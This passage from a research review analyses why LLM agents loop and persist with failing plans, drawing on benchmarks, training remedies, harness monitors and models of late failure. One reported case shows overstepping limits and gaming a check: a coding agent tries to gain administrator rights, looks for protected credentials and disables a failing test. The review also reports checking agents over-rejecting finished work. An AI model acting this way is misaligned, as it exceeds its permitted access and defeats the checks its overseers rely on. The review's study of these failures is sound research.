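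*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from stronger models. In its game, an agent starts at one Wikipedia page and must reach another within 30 steps by choosing links. Every prompt lists the pages visited so far in order, so the agent always has a record of where it has been. The benchmark counts a loop whenever the agent visits a page more than once. This definition is broader than the others because it also includes cases where the agent backs out of a dead end to try another route.

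They also measured recovery, the share of games with a loop that the agent went on to win. A game's difficulty is the smallest number of links between the two pages.

| Difficulty | Model | Games with a loop | Looping games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3 or 4 links) | Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 62% |
| Medium (5 or 6 links) | Kimi K2 | 73% | 29% |
| Medium (5 or 6 links) | Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 17% |
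| Hard (7 or 8 links) | Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 10% |
| Hard (7 or 8 links) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 12% |

The two models in the table recovered most often on the hard games, though Google and Anthropic have both released newer models since. Ziomek and colleagues also report a 1% recovery rate for Claude Opus 4.5 on hard games, but this cannot be right. The model won 18 of the 100 hard games and only about eight of the 100 had no loop, so at least ten of its wins must have come from games with loops.

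In easy games, agents often escape a loop and still win, but in hard games they usually keep looping until they run out of steps. This does not show that loops become more harmful as games get harder, because the agents would probably have lost many of the hard games anyway. Winning also ends the game, which leaves less time to revisit a page.

Ziomek and colleagues also read the reasoning that Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote before each move, in 18 games from each model. About two thirds of the games contained loops, and in nearly all of those the agent noted that it had come back to the same page. Many agents kept alternating between neighbouring pages anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page on the Ionides, a family of art collectors in Britain. At step 9 it was on the page for the Parthenon and chose the link to Athens, reasoning that Athens would lead to the British Museum.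 At step 15 it was back at the Parthenon and chose Athens again for much the same reason. It first mentioned the loop at step 26, when it rejected Athens for that reason, chose Ephesus instead and won.

Earlier models had similar trouble. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) froze agent runs at the moment of a decision and prompted each model for the next action. Some of the frozen histories contained repeated actions that the agent should have noticed and abandoned. In these cases, another model, o4-mini, rated the next action as disregarding the context 21% to 59% of the time, depending on the model tested. The judge agreed with human labels on about 76% of a sample drawn from the whole benchmark, so small differences between models mean little. All the models tested are now old, but the design is useful because the evidence of repetition was always in the input.

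### When nothing in the observation changes

A third explanation is that a failed action can leave the model's input almost unchanged. If the action has no effect, the next observation is the same as the last, and only the history has grown. The model may well produce the same output again.

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, offer this as an interpretation of their experiments with a mechanical puzzle. The puzzle is a lockbox with four movable parts, each with two positions. Whether one part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent cannot see these dependencies, so it has to infer them by trying moves. It has 20 steps to move the part that opens the box. OpenAI's o1 chose the moves, and a robot arm carried them out. The model received colour images, images with depth, or an exact written description of the positions.

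The model solved 80% of its ten trials with each kind of input, but it needed 15 steps to reach that success rate with the exact description and only 11 with colour images. With the images, it misread the result of about 22% of its moves, so Zenkri and Brock suspected that the errors were helping.

They tested the idea in a simulation where GPT-4o chose moves based on written descriptions. With a set probability, the agent received a false report that stated the opposite of what its action had done. Without this noise, the agent solved 23.3% of trials. The success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that level when 40% of the reports were false, then fell with more noise. They counted as a loop any sequence of three or more actions that occurred at least twice in a trial. Loops became less likely and then more likely as noise increased, and were about 26% less likely at 40% noise than with perfect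 reports.

Because Zenkri and Brock controlled the noise, the experiment is evidence that noise changed the agent's performance, although each noise level had only 30 trials. The role of loops is less certain. Success and loops were negatively correlated (*r* = −0.69), but a solved trial ends early, which leaves the agent less time to repeat actions. Success also nearly tripled while loops fell by only about a quarter, so the drop in loops probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Both models are several generations old.

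Randomness in the model's choices had a different effect in CodeGym. Chen and colleagues normally made Qwen3-8B take its most probable action at each step. When they sampled with some randomness instead, the loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3%, but the share of tasks solved also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%. Randomness can apparently help an agent solve more tasks without reducing how often it loops.

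### What training contributes

Training can make a model loop more or less, though nobody has traced a particular loop back to its training data. *TIDE* includes pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they have had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. In Sudoku, Phi-4-reasoning had a loop ratio of 1.0%, compared with 21.0% for the ordinary Phi-4. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the reasoning model had a loop ratio of 35.7%, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary one. The effect of reasoning training on looping therefore seems to depend on the environment.

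The framework also links loops to overconfidence, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning over many turns trapped agents in repetitive reasoning. In their own experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, then trained it further to imitate successful runs. Its loop rate rose again, from 6.5% to 29.7%, even though every example it imitated had solved its task.

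### Loops in the harness code

Sometimes the fault is in the software around the model. A harness may keep calling the model while some condition holds, with no guarantee that the condition will ever end. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these failures infinite agentic loops.

One of their examples comes from a project named bisheng. Its code calls a model and checks whether the response asks for a web search. If so, the code adds the response and a tool message to the history and calls the model again. It stops only when the model's response no longer asks for a tool. Most runs would presumably end after a few rounds, but the code doesn't limit the number of calls or the running time. It contains a break statement, but that exits only a smaller loop inside the main one. The history grows with every round, so each call costs more than the last.

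Hou and colleagues built a program that searches source code for such cases without running it. Across 6,549 agent projects it reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, less than 1% of the total. That figure doesn't measure how often deployed agents loop, because the program looks for repetition that lacks an effective limit, and the researchers excluded failures to make progress that cannot be seen in the code. The CodeGym agents had a limit of 30 rounds and still looped within it. A limit on rounds that covers the whole repeated path fixes the fault Hou and colleagues describe, but it doesn't improve the model's choices before the limit is reached.

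### Remedies

Chen and colleagues compared many remedies on the same 300 CodeGym tasks, using Qwen3-8B each time. For every agent except the full-history one, the harness compressed the history once it passed 4,096 tokens.

| Remedy | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Full history, no compression | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
| Duplicate blocker | 46.7% attempted, 5.7% carried out | 25.3% | 14.7 |
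| Reflection when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Summary with a ledger of past actions | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.5 |
| ACON, a compressor designed for agents | 46.3% | 29.3% | 14.8 |
| Preference training (DeLoop) | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| Preference training with added data (DeLoop-Mix) | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

The duplicate blocker, which is part of the harness, blocks any call that the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. This stops nearly all loops from being carried out, which would matter if each call sent an email or charged a card. But the agent still tried to repeat calls about as often, in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it, and the model still had to generate every blocked call. The blocker can also stop a useful call, since the harness cannot determine in advance whether the result would be new. In the runs without the blocker, about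 30% of repeated calls returned something new.

Reflection, which prompts the model to criticise its own behaviour when a detector finds that it is stuck, barely helped. A simple reminder did no better, with a loop rate of 58.7%. These results are consistent with what happened in the Wikipedia games, where a model could mention a loop in its text and then continue it.

Attempts to fix missing records with better summaries had mixed results. The loop rate was higher with the ledger, which explicitly listed the actions the agent had tried, than with an ordinary summary. Two other summaries that kept an explicit record of past actions had loop rates of 52.0% and 54.0%. ACON did better and raised the share of tasks solved, but its loop rate was still well above the full-history agent's.

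Preference training changes the model itself. Chen and colleagues built training pairs from looping actions in the agent's own runs. Each pair starts from the history just before the loop. The looping action is the rejected choice, and the first later action that was neither a loop nor the same call is the preferred one. In the server run, the second search is rejected and marking the server is preferred. The method needs no human labels, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from runs that failed their task.

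They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on such pairs by minimising

*L* = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*<sup>+</sup>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sup>+</sup>|*x*)) − log(π(*y*<sup>−</sup>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sup>−</sup>|*x*))])

Here *x* is the history, *y*<sup>+</sup> the preferred action and *y*<sup>−</sup> the looping one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more probable relative to the looping one than it was in the original model, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to this change. Both actions are needed in training, since a model trained only to imitate the preferred actions still looped in 37.7% of tasks.

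### Fewer loops, but not always more success

The trained agent mostly learned to avoid the loop, and did not become more likely to take the action that had broken it. At 250 points where agents had looped, the share of looping choices fell from 15.6% to 6.0%. The share that matched the recorded loop-breaking action barely changed, going from 20.8% to 19.2%. The share that submitted a final answer rose from 3.6% to 24.0%.

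An agent that gives up early has few chances to loop. Chen and colleagues consider an agent that cannot tell new actions from repeats, so that each working action after compression has at least a probability δ of being a loop. To average at most ε loops per task, it can average at most ε/δ working actions after compression, which is two when δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5. In one version of their training, with a higher learning rate, the agent stopped early, averaging only 1.6 steps. It looped in 0.7% of tasks but solved only 19.3%, fewer than the untrained model.

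The standard version looped less than the untrained model at every stage of a run, so shorter runs do not explain all of the improvement. On the 164 tasks where it answered within four steps on average, it and the untrained agent both solved 30.1% of runs, but it took 2.7 steps instead of 13.0. These shorter runs save money for anyone paying for the calls.

The training results also help test whether loops cause failure. For Qwen3-8B, looping runs failed 17.2 percentage points more often than loop-free runs. If loops were responsible for that whole gap, cutting the loop rate by 51.2 points should have raised success by about 8.8 points (0.512 × 17.2), but success rose by 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives a rise of 7.1 points, and success actually rose by 7.2, from 45.1% to 52.3%. But when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on pairs from the smaller model's runs, its loop rate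 fell further, from 42.9% to 9.3%, and it solved 44.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than before training.

The reverse also happened when Qwen3-8B was trained only on pairs from environments other than CodeGym. It solved 31.3% of CodeGym tasks while still looping in 55.3% of them. Training changes more than the number of loops, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of a loop. Together they suggest that loops waste a lot of effort but account for only part of the failures that accompany them. Results from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, point the same way. DeLoop-Mix cut the loop rate there from 73.7% to 40.9%, but success fell from 7.0% to 5.8%.

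### Is a loop a case of getting stuck?

An agent is stuck in Woods's sense only if it repeats behaviour that once worked and has evidence that it no longer does. Most of the loops in these studies do not clearly meet that test, and none of the detectors checks whether a repeated action ever succeeded. When Gemini 3 chose Athens again from the Parthenon page, it was repeating a failure, because that choice had not led it to its target the first time. An agent that keeps trying to move a lockbox part that never moved is also repeating a failure.

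The server search is a less obvious case because the first call worked, returning the position of a server the agent needed to deal with. The search kept returning that server because nothing about it had changed. It is therefore better to call this a loop and keep Woods's term for cases where conditions have changed. If receiving the answer counted as a change in conditions, repeating any useful call would count as getting stuck.

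When an agent loops because a record is missing, the answer also depends on which unit we choose, as it did for the agent that went back to the old install command.

Another of Ziomek and colleagues' games comes closer to what Woods describes. Gemini 3 was looking for Rojhuwas, a village in the Indian district of Rewari. By step 8 it had reached the pages for Rewari and for Bawal, the subdistrict that contains the village. Neither page linked to the village, but the agent moved back and forth between them for most of the remaining steps. The individual clicks had never worked, but the strategy of moving to pages closer to the target had brought the agent almost all the way there, and the agent kept using it after it stopped helping. A detector that compares single actions would record the repeated clicks but not show that the agent was sticking to a plan that had worked earlier.

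## Why do agents keep to a plan after the evidence has turned against it?

An agent can do something new at every step and still persist with a plan that its own results have refuted. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describe an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash that had to fix a bug in a Python library whose source folder was read-only. By step 5 the agent had tried to edit the file, found that the folder belonged to the administrator account, and failed to change the permissions. Only someone with higher privileges could restore access. The agent retried the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, looked for protected credentials, edited a throwaway copy and disabled the failing test, until it ran out of steps. A loop detector would have caught little of this, because most of the actions differed, even though they all served the same plan of finishing the repair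 without help.

Agents keep to a failing plan in at least three situations. An agent may misread the problem at the start and never revise its diagnosis. It may keep following a plan that worked until the environment changed. Or it may apply a habit from training to a task where it doesn't fit. Only an agent whose plan worked earlier in the same run meets the test for getting stuck.

### Reusing a plan or giving up

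*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. The cybersecurity part compared the persistence of two openly released models, called Model E and Model F, on hacking puzzles from the Intercode and Cybench benchmarks. Model E made an identical tool call three or more times in a row in 28.9% of samples, and Model F did so in 12.4%.

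A separate measure, stagnant reasoning, compares the text an agent writes before successive actions. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. A sample counted as stagnant if the similarity between successive steps exceeded 75%. For example, two steps with 24 distinct words each, 21 of them shared, have 27 distinct words between them and a similarity of 21/27, or 78%. Model E's reasoning stagnated in 55.3% of samples and Model F's in 3.6%. At least 26% of Model E's samples therefore contained stagnant reasoning without three identical calls in a row.

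The measure tracks wording, which is only a rough guide to plans. It misses an agent that keeps to a failed plan but describes it in new words. It also wrongly flagged an agent that wrote the same paragraph twice because it was trying to give up and the system wasn't responding.

With the standard prompt, Model F abandoned about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E abandoned fewer than 10%. Model E used up its token allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, and doubling the allowance produced almost no extra successes. Model E solved more puzzles than Model F (67.5% against 56.5% on Intercode and 10.5% against 8.2% on Cybench), but the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that persistence helped. Model F may also have had good reason to abandon some runs, because 40% of its failed Intercode runs showed signs of a fault in the test environment, compared with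 13% of Model E's.

### A wrong first diagnosis

Early mistakes are hard to undo even in ordinary conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) simulated users who revealed what they wanted over several messages. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance averaged 39% lower than when the model received the whole request at once. The models made assumptions early, produced a full solution too soon and then relied on it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the cause, attributing the drop to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it rather than to a lack of ability. They report that their method of addressing this gap greatly reduces the drop.

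*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses the term "premature commitment" for cases where an agent settles on an interpretation so early that it fails to make useful revisions. A run can look coherent whether the first interpretation was right or wrong, so a single run may not reveal the problem. The paper proposes running the same task several times and measuring how similar the model's internal states are at a given step. High similarity would show that the runs have converged, but it could be on the correct interpretation.

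Agents can also gather a lot of information without testing the assumption their plan depends on. In a business simulation from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), an agent using Qwen3.5-397B formed an optimistic plan in month 0 without checking the company's internal records. It spent months 1 to 24 running forecasts that reinforced the plan, and put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone.

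Xiao and Yu studied this under controlled conditions in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026). Their agents searched small collections of documents about fictional people and events. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points, but Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

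The models failed at different stages. GPT-5.6 Sol's searches turned up contrary evidence less often when the user had suggested an answer, but in the runs where it opened such evidence, it never gave the user's answer. MiniMax M2.5 found contrary evidence about as often with a suggestion as without one, but in 45% of the runs where it opened some, its reply was wrong and contained the user's suggestion. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure may be partly due to the search tool, which matches keywords, so a query containing the suggested name will favour documents that mention it.

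In another experiment, Xiao and Yu inserted ten fabricated search steps leading to a dead end into the agent's history before it began. Other agents received an equally long history of irrelevant searches. The researchers then recorded whether the agent switched to a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the irrelevant history and 23.5% with the dead end, so the content of the failed work mattered much more than its length. The effect was smaller in seven other models, whose switch rates were 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points lower with the dead end than with the irrelevant history, including 15 points lower for Opus 5. MiniMax showed no drop.

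### A plan that worked until something changed

Psychologists have long studied this problem with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches cards by shape, colour or number and learns only whether each match is right. Once the player has found the rule, it changes without notice. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave a version of the test to language models and warned them in the instructions that the rule would change. All the models were less accurate than people. People made fewer errors based on the old rule once they had inferred the new one, but the models' errors did not decline as they saw more of the new rule. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for models that process images. Both studies predate current models.

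*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on something closer to a software update. It gave 28 tools meaningless names, so an agent had to try each one to learn what it did. Each episode had five tasks, and before each new task the benchmark rotated seven of the tools' names among those seven tools. An agent that had learned the name of the tool for reading files might find that the name now belonged to the tool for listing folders.

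Claude Sonnet 5 still completed every episode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90%. But Sonnet 5 needed 194 actions per completed episode, up from 116 without the changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 152, up from 81. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 calls per task using an outdated name, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. Calling an old name once is a sensible way to check whether it still works, so only further calls suggest that the agent is failing to update.

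The agents could have searched with fewer calls. If the old name for reading files now lists folders, the agent can look up the previous name for listing folders and call that, repeating this step until it finds the tool for reading files. For an agent that has already identified all 28 tools, this takes at most six extra calls after each change, or 24 per episode. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generally searched more exhaustively. Neither had identified all the tools by the end of the first task, so some of their extra actions went to identifying tools for the first time.

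Agents may also notice a failure and misunderstand it. *STT-Arena* (2026) compares successful and failed runs in environments that change partway through. One agent kept retrying a route after it became blocked. Others saw an abnormal result but did not infer that the wider situation had changed. Some adapted but stopped after one corrective action succeeded, without checking whether the whole task was complete.

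Agents sometimes keep to a plan even after the goal itself has changed. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents pursued one goal and were then given the opposite one. The researchers made the change by rewriting the original instructions, without a new message announcing it. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched, and models from the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash families switched immediately. The models that failed may have missed the edit, or the long record of earlier work may have outweighed it.

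### Habits carried over from training

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents on command-line tasks that look familiar but contain an unexpected obstacle. They took a successful run, identified a condition it had relied on, such as a folder being writable, and changed the environment so that this condition no longer held. They kept the instructions and the test for success the same, and checked that the task was still solvable. Seven models attempted both versions.

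| Model | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

These failures resemble getting stuck, but each agent began its run after the environment had changed, so its log would contain no earlier success with the plan. The agent more likely assumed the folder was writable because that was usually true in training.

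GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised in about 80% of runs that something was different. GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs, and Grok in 47.1%. The weaker models retried failed approaches more often and tended to stop early. GPT-5.5 has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers used it to build the tasks, check that they were solvable and judge the trajectories. OpenAI has since released newer models.

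When the instructions disclosed the change, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of their lost performance. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out what has changed, but some of it remained even when the models were told.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that coding agents, like the one in the read-only folder, keep trying when a task is impossible because developers train them to complete tasks. The researchers ran eight models on repair tasks with deliberate faults in the environment. When a fault required outside help, agents had enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34% of runs continued until they hit a limit. The researchers did not compare models with different training, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The habit is also not universal, since the two GPT-5.6 models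 never hit the limit.

### Is it escalation of commitment?

People also persist with failing plans, which organisational researchers call escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists several explanations. People may want to justify what they have already spent (the sunk-cost effect), feel responsible for the original decision or believe the project is nearly finished.

Language models show little sign of these motives. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) looked for a sunk-cost effect in GPT-OSS-120B under twelve conditions, with 160 responses in each. The effect was zero in nine conditions and never exceeded 0.019. Yet the same model had the largest drop in the table above, from 78.6% to 29.4%, so a model can adapt badly without showing a sunk-cost effect.

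Xiao and Yu also tested whether being responsible for the earlier work affected persistence. They described identical work either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant, and found no detectable difference in how often agents changed course. These results suggest that persistence comes mainly from what the history contains, which may lead the model to continue in the same way, and less from anything like pride or regret.

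Findings from human studies may not apply to agents. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated an experiment on when people abandon a goal, this time with language models, and most models' behaviour differed from the human averages.

### The cost of changing plan too soon

A simple remedy would be to make an agent change its plan after two failures. But good plans also fail sometimes, and new plans can be expensive. Suppose that an agent's plan is sound with probability *p* = 0.8. Each attempt costs one step. If the plan is sound, an attempt still fails with probability *f*, perhaps because the network times out. If it is unsound, every attempt fails. A replacement plan always works but takes *R* = 40 steps. An agent that switches after *k* failures will use, on average,

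*p*[(1 − *f*<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *f*) + *R* *f*<sup>*k*</sup>] + (1 − *p*)(*k* + *R*)

steps. The table shows the result for an unreliable tool (*f* = 0.5) and a reliable one (*f* = 0.05).

| Failures before switching | Average steps, unreliable tool | Average steps, reliable tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 10.8 |

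With the reliable tool, the best threshold for abandoning the plan is two failures, because by then there is only a 1% chance that the plan is sound. With the unreliable tool, that chance is still 50% after two failures, and abandoning the plan then leads to a loss over 50% greater than waiting for seven.

The content of an error can matter more than the number of errors. If the first message says that a tool no longer exists, even one retry is pointless. Toh and colleagues tested the reverse case, where a retry could succeed, by making 15% of valid calls time out at random. Sonnet 5 immediately retried 71.8% of these calls, while GPT-OSS-20B never did and often dropped correct beliefs about what a tool did. When the researchers combined timeouts, changing names and time limits, the average completion rate across 15 models was 3%, compared with 93% with normal tool names and none of these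 difficulties.

Some card-sorting studies measure both kinds of error. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) counts how often a model returns to a rule that feedback has shown to be wrong, and separately counts errors made after the model has learned the current rule. A model that switched rules at every opportunity would make few errors of the first kind and many of the second.

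Agents may need help keeping a good plan as well as dropping a bad one. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent playing puzzle games had an external record of its commitments. When the researchers removed the record, the rate of abandoning goals rose from 0% to 100%. But they could measure the rate in only two runs without the record, so the result needs replication.

### Fresh starts

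A fresh start clears the history and gives the model the original task again. Adnan and Kuhn (2025) tested this in *The Debugging Decay Index* on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They first measured how quickly repeated debugging stops working, using the curve *E*(*t*) = *E*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, where *E*(*t*) is the effectiveness of attempt *t*, *E*<sub>0</sub> is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every (ln 2)/λ attempts, which was about 0.9 attempts for Phi-4 (λ = 0.768).

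The problems still unsolved after several attempts are usually the harder ones, so the decline doesn't prove that the models were sticking with bad ideas. Comparing fresh starts with continued debugging gives better evidence, because both had six attempts in total. Restarting raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 72.6% to 82.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's from 84.1% to 92.1%. Codestral's rate fell from 89.0% to 88.4% with an early restart but rose to 91.5% with a later one. The models are all old, and HumanEval is too easy for current ones, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem in about two attempts.

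Restarting a long agent run is riskier because it also erases what the agent has learned. External notes can preserve some of that knowledge. When Toh and colleagues let agents keep a record of tools and successful procedures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate in the hardest condition rose from 20% to 50%. But the notes could become outdated. With notes, Qwen 3.6 27B called fewer outdated tool names, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 called slightly more.

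### Explicit re-planning

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on both original and changed environments, then asked it to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding the labels at test time raised its success rate on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training a model with the labels from the start raised the rate to 37.9%. Rewarding particular sequences of labels added less than one point at best, and one reward scheme cut the rate to 25.1%.

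The environments used in training made a larger difference. Qwen3-8B solved 11.1% of the changed tasks after training only on ordinary tasks, and 29.5% when half of the training tasks had changed environments. Ordinary training also widened the gap between its success rates on original and changed tasks from 29 to 46 percentage points, because the model improved mostly on the original ones.

Another approach is to tell an agent to look for evidence against its leading answer. When Xiao and Yu did this in the runs where the user had suggested a wrong answer, accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary evidence more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The instruction may not help a model that has trouble using the evidence it finds.

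The environment can also force a new plan. In one example from *C-World* (2026), the researchers withdrew a tool that an agent was relying on too heavily, and the agent recovered by using another.

### Outside reviewers

A reviewer outside the agent doesn't have to share its assumptions. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback but often fixed an error once they knew where it was.

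Chen, Zhao and colleagues built a simple rule-based monitor into the harness. It watched for combinations of evidence, such as a refused edit, a folder owned by the administrator and a failed attempt to change permissions. When it found one, it reminded the agent to consider what work was still possible and offered a partly completed request for help. With this monitor, Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in 42.5% of runs that needed it, up from 16.3%. Once a script had removed the obstacle, the agent completed 21.8% of the repairs, up from 7.6%. On tasks without obstacles, its success rate barely changed.

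Most other models needed less prompting. Giving agents a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that hit a limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. But in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed the task to a human without a repair, though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls.

Reviewers can also push an agent away from a correct result. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes over-rejection, where a checking agent rejects work that already meets the goal, as a common failure in multi-agent systems.

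## Do agents decompensate, or do their errors simply add up?

AI agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. That alone doesn't show that they decompensate, because a longer task also gives an agent more chances to make an ordinary mistake. Two simple models of late failure make the difference between these explanations clearer.

In the first model, every step has the same probability of success, and a single mistake ruins the task. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 20-step task 82% of the time, a 69-step task half the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37). Its errors simply add up, and after 99 correct steps it is still as likely to get the next one right as it was at the start.

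In the second model, an unrepaired fault adds one unit of extra work at step 1, two at step 2, three at step 3 and so on. The agent can absorb 20 units a step, so it clears all its work for the first 20 steps, and anyone checking its results would find nothing wrong. It leaves one unit undone at step 21 and two more at step 22. By step 30 the backlog is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, and by step 40 it is 210.

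Only the second agent decompensates. The two models make different predictions:

| | Fixed chance of error | Growing fault |
|---|---|---|
| When runs fail | At any step, with equal risk at each | Soon after capacity runs out |
| Effort per step before failure | Flat | Rising while results stay normal |
| Effect of doubling what the agent can absorb | None | The backlog starts at step 41 instead of step 21 |

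Effort is the most informative of these, because other processes can also make failures come late and close together.

### Does success decline geometrically?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the first model by giving agents tasks with a known number of dependent steps, from 2 to 32. In three of the four tasks, the agent had to keep several account balances up to date, follow a variable through a series of reassignments, or apply edits to a short string. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Software checked the results against the right answers. The 10,664 runs came from nine language models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have long since overtaken.

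If each step succeeds with probability *r*, a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r*<sup>*H*</sup>, so success declines geometrically as tasks get longer. Mittal compared this curve with a straight line and with a threshold, where success holds steady up to some length and then drops, for each of the 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric curve fitted best in 28, and the other eight looked like thresholds.

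Mittal also reports that the hazard (the risk of failure at each step) rises during a run. In long runs, agents got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third. This seems to contradict a fixed *r*.

Both results can be true, because the geometric curve depends only on when a run makes its first mistake, while the accuracy figures also include the steps after it. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its steps right until its first mistake and 30% afterwards, because later steps build on a wrong result. Its chance of completing *H* steps without a mistake is exactly 0.9<sup>*H*</sup>. But its average accuracy falls from 90% at step 1 to 53% at step 10 and 33% at step 30, because more runs have already gone wrong.

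Mittal's other observations fit this explanation. Agents rarely recovered after an error, and in the string-editing task one wrong edit spoiled every later result. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the hazard rose, meaning the risk that a run that has not yet failed will fail at the next step. The first error also tended to come about a third of the way through a run, which is early for an agent that is supposed to compensate successfully for a long time.

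A single value of *r* cannot describe all the results, though. Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But if every step had a reliability of 0.61, success at 8 steps would be 0.61<sup>8</sup>, or only about 2%. The projections may be averages of separate curves for each model and task. Such an average flattens out as tasks get longer, because only the most reliable pairs of model and task still succeed, so it doesn't predict how any particular agent will do.

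The hidden chain gives the best reason to doubt a fixed *r*. Under the geometric model, doubling a task's length squares its success rate. The last column applies this rule to the rate at 8 links.

| Model | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | Predicted at 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
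| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B did far worse at 16 links than the rule predicts. GPT-4o-mini dropped earlier, from 100% at 4 links to 20% at 8. These sudden drops look more like decompensation. But every rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs. An agent might instead have lost count of the links or stopped writing its tool calls in the required format. The format problem affected 21% of runs across the study and became more common with length. Inspecting the sixteenth link also takes no more work than inspecting the first, so the task has no obvious growing fault for an agent to compensate for.

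### Is the history a growing burden?

The history that the model has to read does grow in every run. An agent might cope with it up to some length and then fail. Mittal tested this by presenting the first three tasks in three ways. The natural version gave the agent one instruction per turn and kept the full history. The compressed version gave the same instructions over the same turns, but kept only the recent history and a record of the current state. The padded version put all the instructions into a single turn.

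Success was highest with the full history at every length. Each doubling of the task's length cut the odds of success by about 36% in the natural version and 50% in the compressed one. The log-odds slopes were −0.44 and −0.69, and the difference between them is very unlikely to be due to chance. The padded version started with a lower success rate but declined at about the same pace as the natural one.

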